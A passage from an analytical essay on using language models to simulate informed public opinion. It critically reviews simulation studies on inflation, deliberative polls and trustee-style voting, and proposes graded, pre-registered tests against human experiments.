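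Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and 200 simulated people, telling the model to answer as if it were living at the date of each wave. The simulated people also responded less to information when inflation was high. The researchers then extended the simulation to more than 50 waves going back to 1990, when nobody had run the human experiment.

They had several reasons to think this would work. Over the longer period, the simulated people's starting expectations had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the University of Michigan's consumer survey. The instruction about dates also seemed to work. None of the simulated people knew of the September 11 attacks when answering as of August 2001, and all of them did as of October. The general pattern continued, though more weakly. The correlation between inflation and the response to the figure for recent inflation fell from 0.92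 in the original waves to 0.61 in the longer series, and the correlation for the Federal Reserve's target fell from 0.73 to 0.18.

The simulated responses matched people's less closely than the shared pattern suggests. Across waves, the correlation between simulated and human responses was 0.62 for recent inflation, 0.71 for the target and −0.24 for the forecast, or 0.31 with all three pooled. With only ten, seven and six waves respectively, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero by the usual test. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise in the human data explains the negative correlation. That is possible, but if so, the same data can't give the simulation much support either.

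In later slides, Wu and colleagues report rerunning the simulation with 200 new simulated people and, separately, with GPT-5.1. The new responses had pooled correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 with the original simulation, but only 0.22 and 0.26 with the human results. The agreement between simulations shows that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate.

The other checks are also indirect. The Michigan survey measures what people expect before they receive information, while the simulation is supposed to show how they respond to it. GPT-4.1 was also trained on text up to June 2024, which probably included the survey's results. And even if a model correctly answers that it has no knowledge of an attack that came after the simulated date, its numerical answers can still reflect later inflation. The simulation alone can't show whether the correlation of 0.18 arose because the response to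 the Federal Reserve's target really depended less on inflation before 2018 or because the model is less accurate for earlier years.

Even so, this extension is much safer than one from single facts to full information. The simulated people still answer the same question after reading one number, and in most years since 1990 inflation was within the range that the original experiment covered. Other economists also ran information experiments on inflation before 2018, so part of the extension could be checked against human results. But each added fact makes Marta less like anyone who has been in an experiment, and there are no old records of fully informed residents to compare her with.

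### Changes that facts may not produce

Some of the things that would change Marta's preferences are experiences rather than facts she could read. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument about what Paul calls transformative experiences. People who have never had a child can't learn from a description what being a parent is like, so they can't know how good or bad it would be for them. Having a child teaches them this, and may also change what they care about, so that a person who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home.

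If Paul is right, a person can't rationally decide whether to have a child by estimating how much they would value each outcome. Villiger thinks a model can't supply the missing estimate from the person's messages, photographs and viewing habits. Suppose a model predicts that someone would enjoy being a parent because they watch many videos of babies. That prediction depends on the assumption that people who watch such videos usually enjoy being parents, so it is a prediction about similar people. A model could instead use only the person's own past choices, but none of those was about having a child.

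Someone who only wants an accurate prediction can reply that this doesn't matter. Forecasts of how people respond to a parking figure also rely on what similar people did, and they can still be correct. Many people have become parents, so researchers could ask childless people what they want, record a model's predictions, and compare the predictions with what the same people want after having a child.

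A correct prediction would still leave open whether a person's present or future self should count. Suppose Marta has a baby, starts driving to a nursery and turns against the bus lanes. She now knows what it is like to cross town with a crying infant, but she also cares more about her own convenience. It isn't clear whether she has become a better judge of the bus lanes or just has different interests. Villiger similarly argues that even perfect predictions wouldn't settle how much weight to give present and future values, because that is a normative question.

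In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy argue that a treatment that radically changes people creates a mismatch between the treated and control groups that the data can't reveal. Even with random assignment, researchers who found a difference between the groups couldn't tell whether the same people had responded to the treatment or had become relevantly different people. Learning a fact about who pays a tax is unlikely to cause this problem.

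The council could instead ask only what residents would want if they knew the costs, the effects on traffic and the experience of other towns, but kept their present values. The steps in this partial idealization are of the same kind as those in the experiments. But it leaves out some of what Brandt and Railton wanted, since vivid knowledge of an unfamiliar life may require living it, and Brandt expected information to change some basic desires.

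### Whether the steps combine

In the simplest cases, the effects of facts add up. When Marta learned both who pays the inheritance tax and where the money goes, the combined effect was exactly the sum of the separate effects, because each fact concerned a different thing she cares about. Many real facts may be like this, at least roughly.

Some facts change the effect of others. Faster buses, for example, are worthless to someone whose route is about to close. Small errors can also add up until the limit on the total error is larger than the opinion scale. But these problems arise mainly when a model works through the facts one at a time. A developer could avoid them by giving the model all the facts together and asking for the final opinion.

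This is a good reply, but it weakens the original argument. A direct forecast no longer consists of steps that experiments have tested, so success on single facts supports it only by making it more likely that the model tracks reasons. In the example above, that support amounted to three percentage points. The developer therefore needs tests on bundles of facts.

Such tests have had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually got the direction of effects right in groups as well as individuals, which suggests that some of its ability carries over to a more complicated setting. But the simulated citizens in Jang and colleagues' nuclear poll did much worse than a forecast of "no change".

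In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models answer as participants in America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas, before and after reading its briefing materials. On five questions about people in the other party, such as whether they think clearly, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
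| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the real participants also spent a long weekend talking to members of the other party, which may be what made them less hostile. The briefing alone might have changed nothing, in which case DeepSeek gave the best answer. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where its answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on only 12 of 47.

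Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The people simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini still became less hostile to their political opponents by 0.75 points, more than three times the change among real participants after the whole weekend. These articles give no reason to think better of political opponents, so a large part of the models' apparent response to information must have some other cause.

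### Long-term interests and the model's own opinion

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found signs that a model predicting far beyond its tests often bases its answer on its own opinion. They had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes or a no would serve the voter in the short and the long term, and a weighted sum of these estimates determined the vote. They also recorded how each model voted when representing no one, which they call its default.

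On issues where experts disagree, such as immigration and the minimum wage, delegates' votes matched the model's default 57 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the model. The match rate rose to 72 to 83 percent when trustees gave most weight to the long term. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

The votes the models cast for Republicans changed most. They matched the default 19 percent of the time when the models acted as delegates and 62 percent when they acted as trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. The gap between the parties therefore shrank from 73 to 24 points, even though no voter had learned anything.

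Trustees also moved towards expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. The models' default answers already matched the experts on all five, so a model that just repeated its defaults would have produced the same shift as one that weighed the evidence. Researchers could tell the two apart by using local questions on which the model has no settled default, or subjects where its default is wrong.

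Because the voters were invented, nobody can say what they would really want. Long-term interests aren't the same as informed preferences, though some defaults may be what most people would support if they knew more. But the default is the answer the model gives when there is no voter, so the closer the trustees' votes come to it, the less the voters' own values can be affecting the result. If a council asked such a model what its residents would want on reflection about bus lanes, the answer might mostly reflect the model's own default.

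### A graded series of tests

Instead of going straight from single facts to full information, researchers could lengthen the step gradually and test each length on real people.

| Test | What chance decides | Forecasts to beat | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Who learns it | No change; the average effect of earlier facts | The model can't predict even the shortest step |
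| Crossed facts | Which of several facts each person learns | The sum of the single-fact effects | Facts don't combine as the model predicts |
| A course | Who gets a place | No change; the sum of the main facts' effects | The model misjudges what people learn, accept or remember over weeks |
| A deliberation | Who receives an invitation | No change; the effect of a course on the same subject | The model misjudges the effects of discussion |

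The forecasts in the third column ensure that a model gets no credit on one test for an ability it has already shown on an easier one. If the effects of two facts add up, anyone who knows the single-fact results can predict the combined effect, so the model shows something new only when it identifies the pairs whose effects don't add up. A course could admit people by lottery, which would avoid the self-selection in most of the death penalty studies. Researchers have already randomized invitations to a deliberation in the Tanzania poll.

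Developers should register their predictions before each experiment, along with the margin of error that counts as a pass. Shao and colleagues show how much the margin matters. With a fixed margin of 0.2 standard deviations, a simulation that ignored the treatments was expected to beat "no change" on 1.58 of the 156 comparisons. When they allowed the margin to vary by comparison after seeing the predictions, the expected number rose to 48.9, not far below GPT-4's 63.

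Researchers should also hold out whole topics, so that a developer who has tuned a model on taxes and immigration has to predict results on a new topic, such as organ donation. If the model's errors are small for new facts about taxes but large for organ donation, it has probably learned how opinions of taxes usually change. Choosing the topics at random from a list drawn up in advance would also help. Hullman and colleagues explain that random sampling from a defined set of scenarios, with separate data for tuning and testing, gives a fair estimate of accuracy across the whole set, even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios. The estimate doesn't apply to anything outside the list.

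Failures in the later tests would be harder to interpret. If a model predicts the effects of crossed facts well but mispredicts the effect of a course, it may have misjudged how much students would forget, or the teacher may have influenced them in ways that no idealization should include. If it mispredicts the effect of a deliberation, the participants may have softened their views because they liked one another. Researchers would have to measure what people learned and believed before attributing a failure to the model's account of how people respond to reasons.

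A clear failure on single facts is harder to explain away, provided that the experiments were large enough for an accurate model to pass. The argument for trusting longer extrapolations assumes success on single facts, so it no longer applies. A model that fails on single facts might still predict the effects of courses well, perhaps because those effects are larger, but its developers would have to show this by testing it on courses.

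The invented probabilities from earlier show the same asymmetry. Passing the single-fact test raised the probability that the model tracks reasons from 50 to 53 percent, while failing it would have lowered the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33 percent. A pass was likely under both hypotheses, so it changed the probability little, but a model that tracks reasons was half as likely to fail as one that has learned patterns. The test on bundles is informative either way. If a model had passed on single facts, passing on bundles would raise the probability from 53 percent to about 80, and failing would lower it to about 30.
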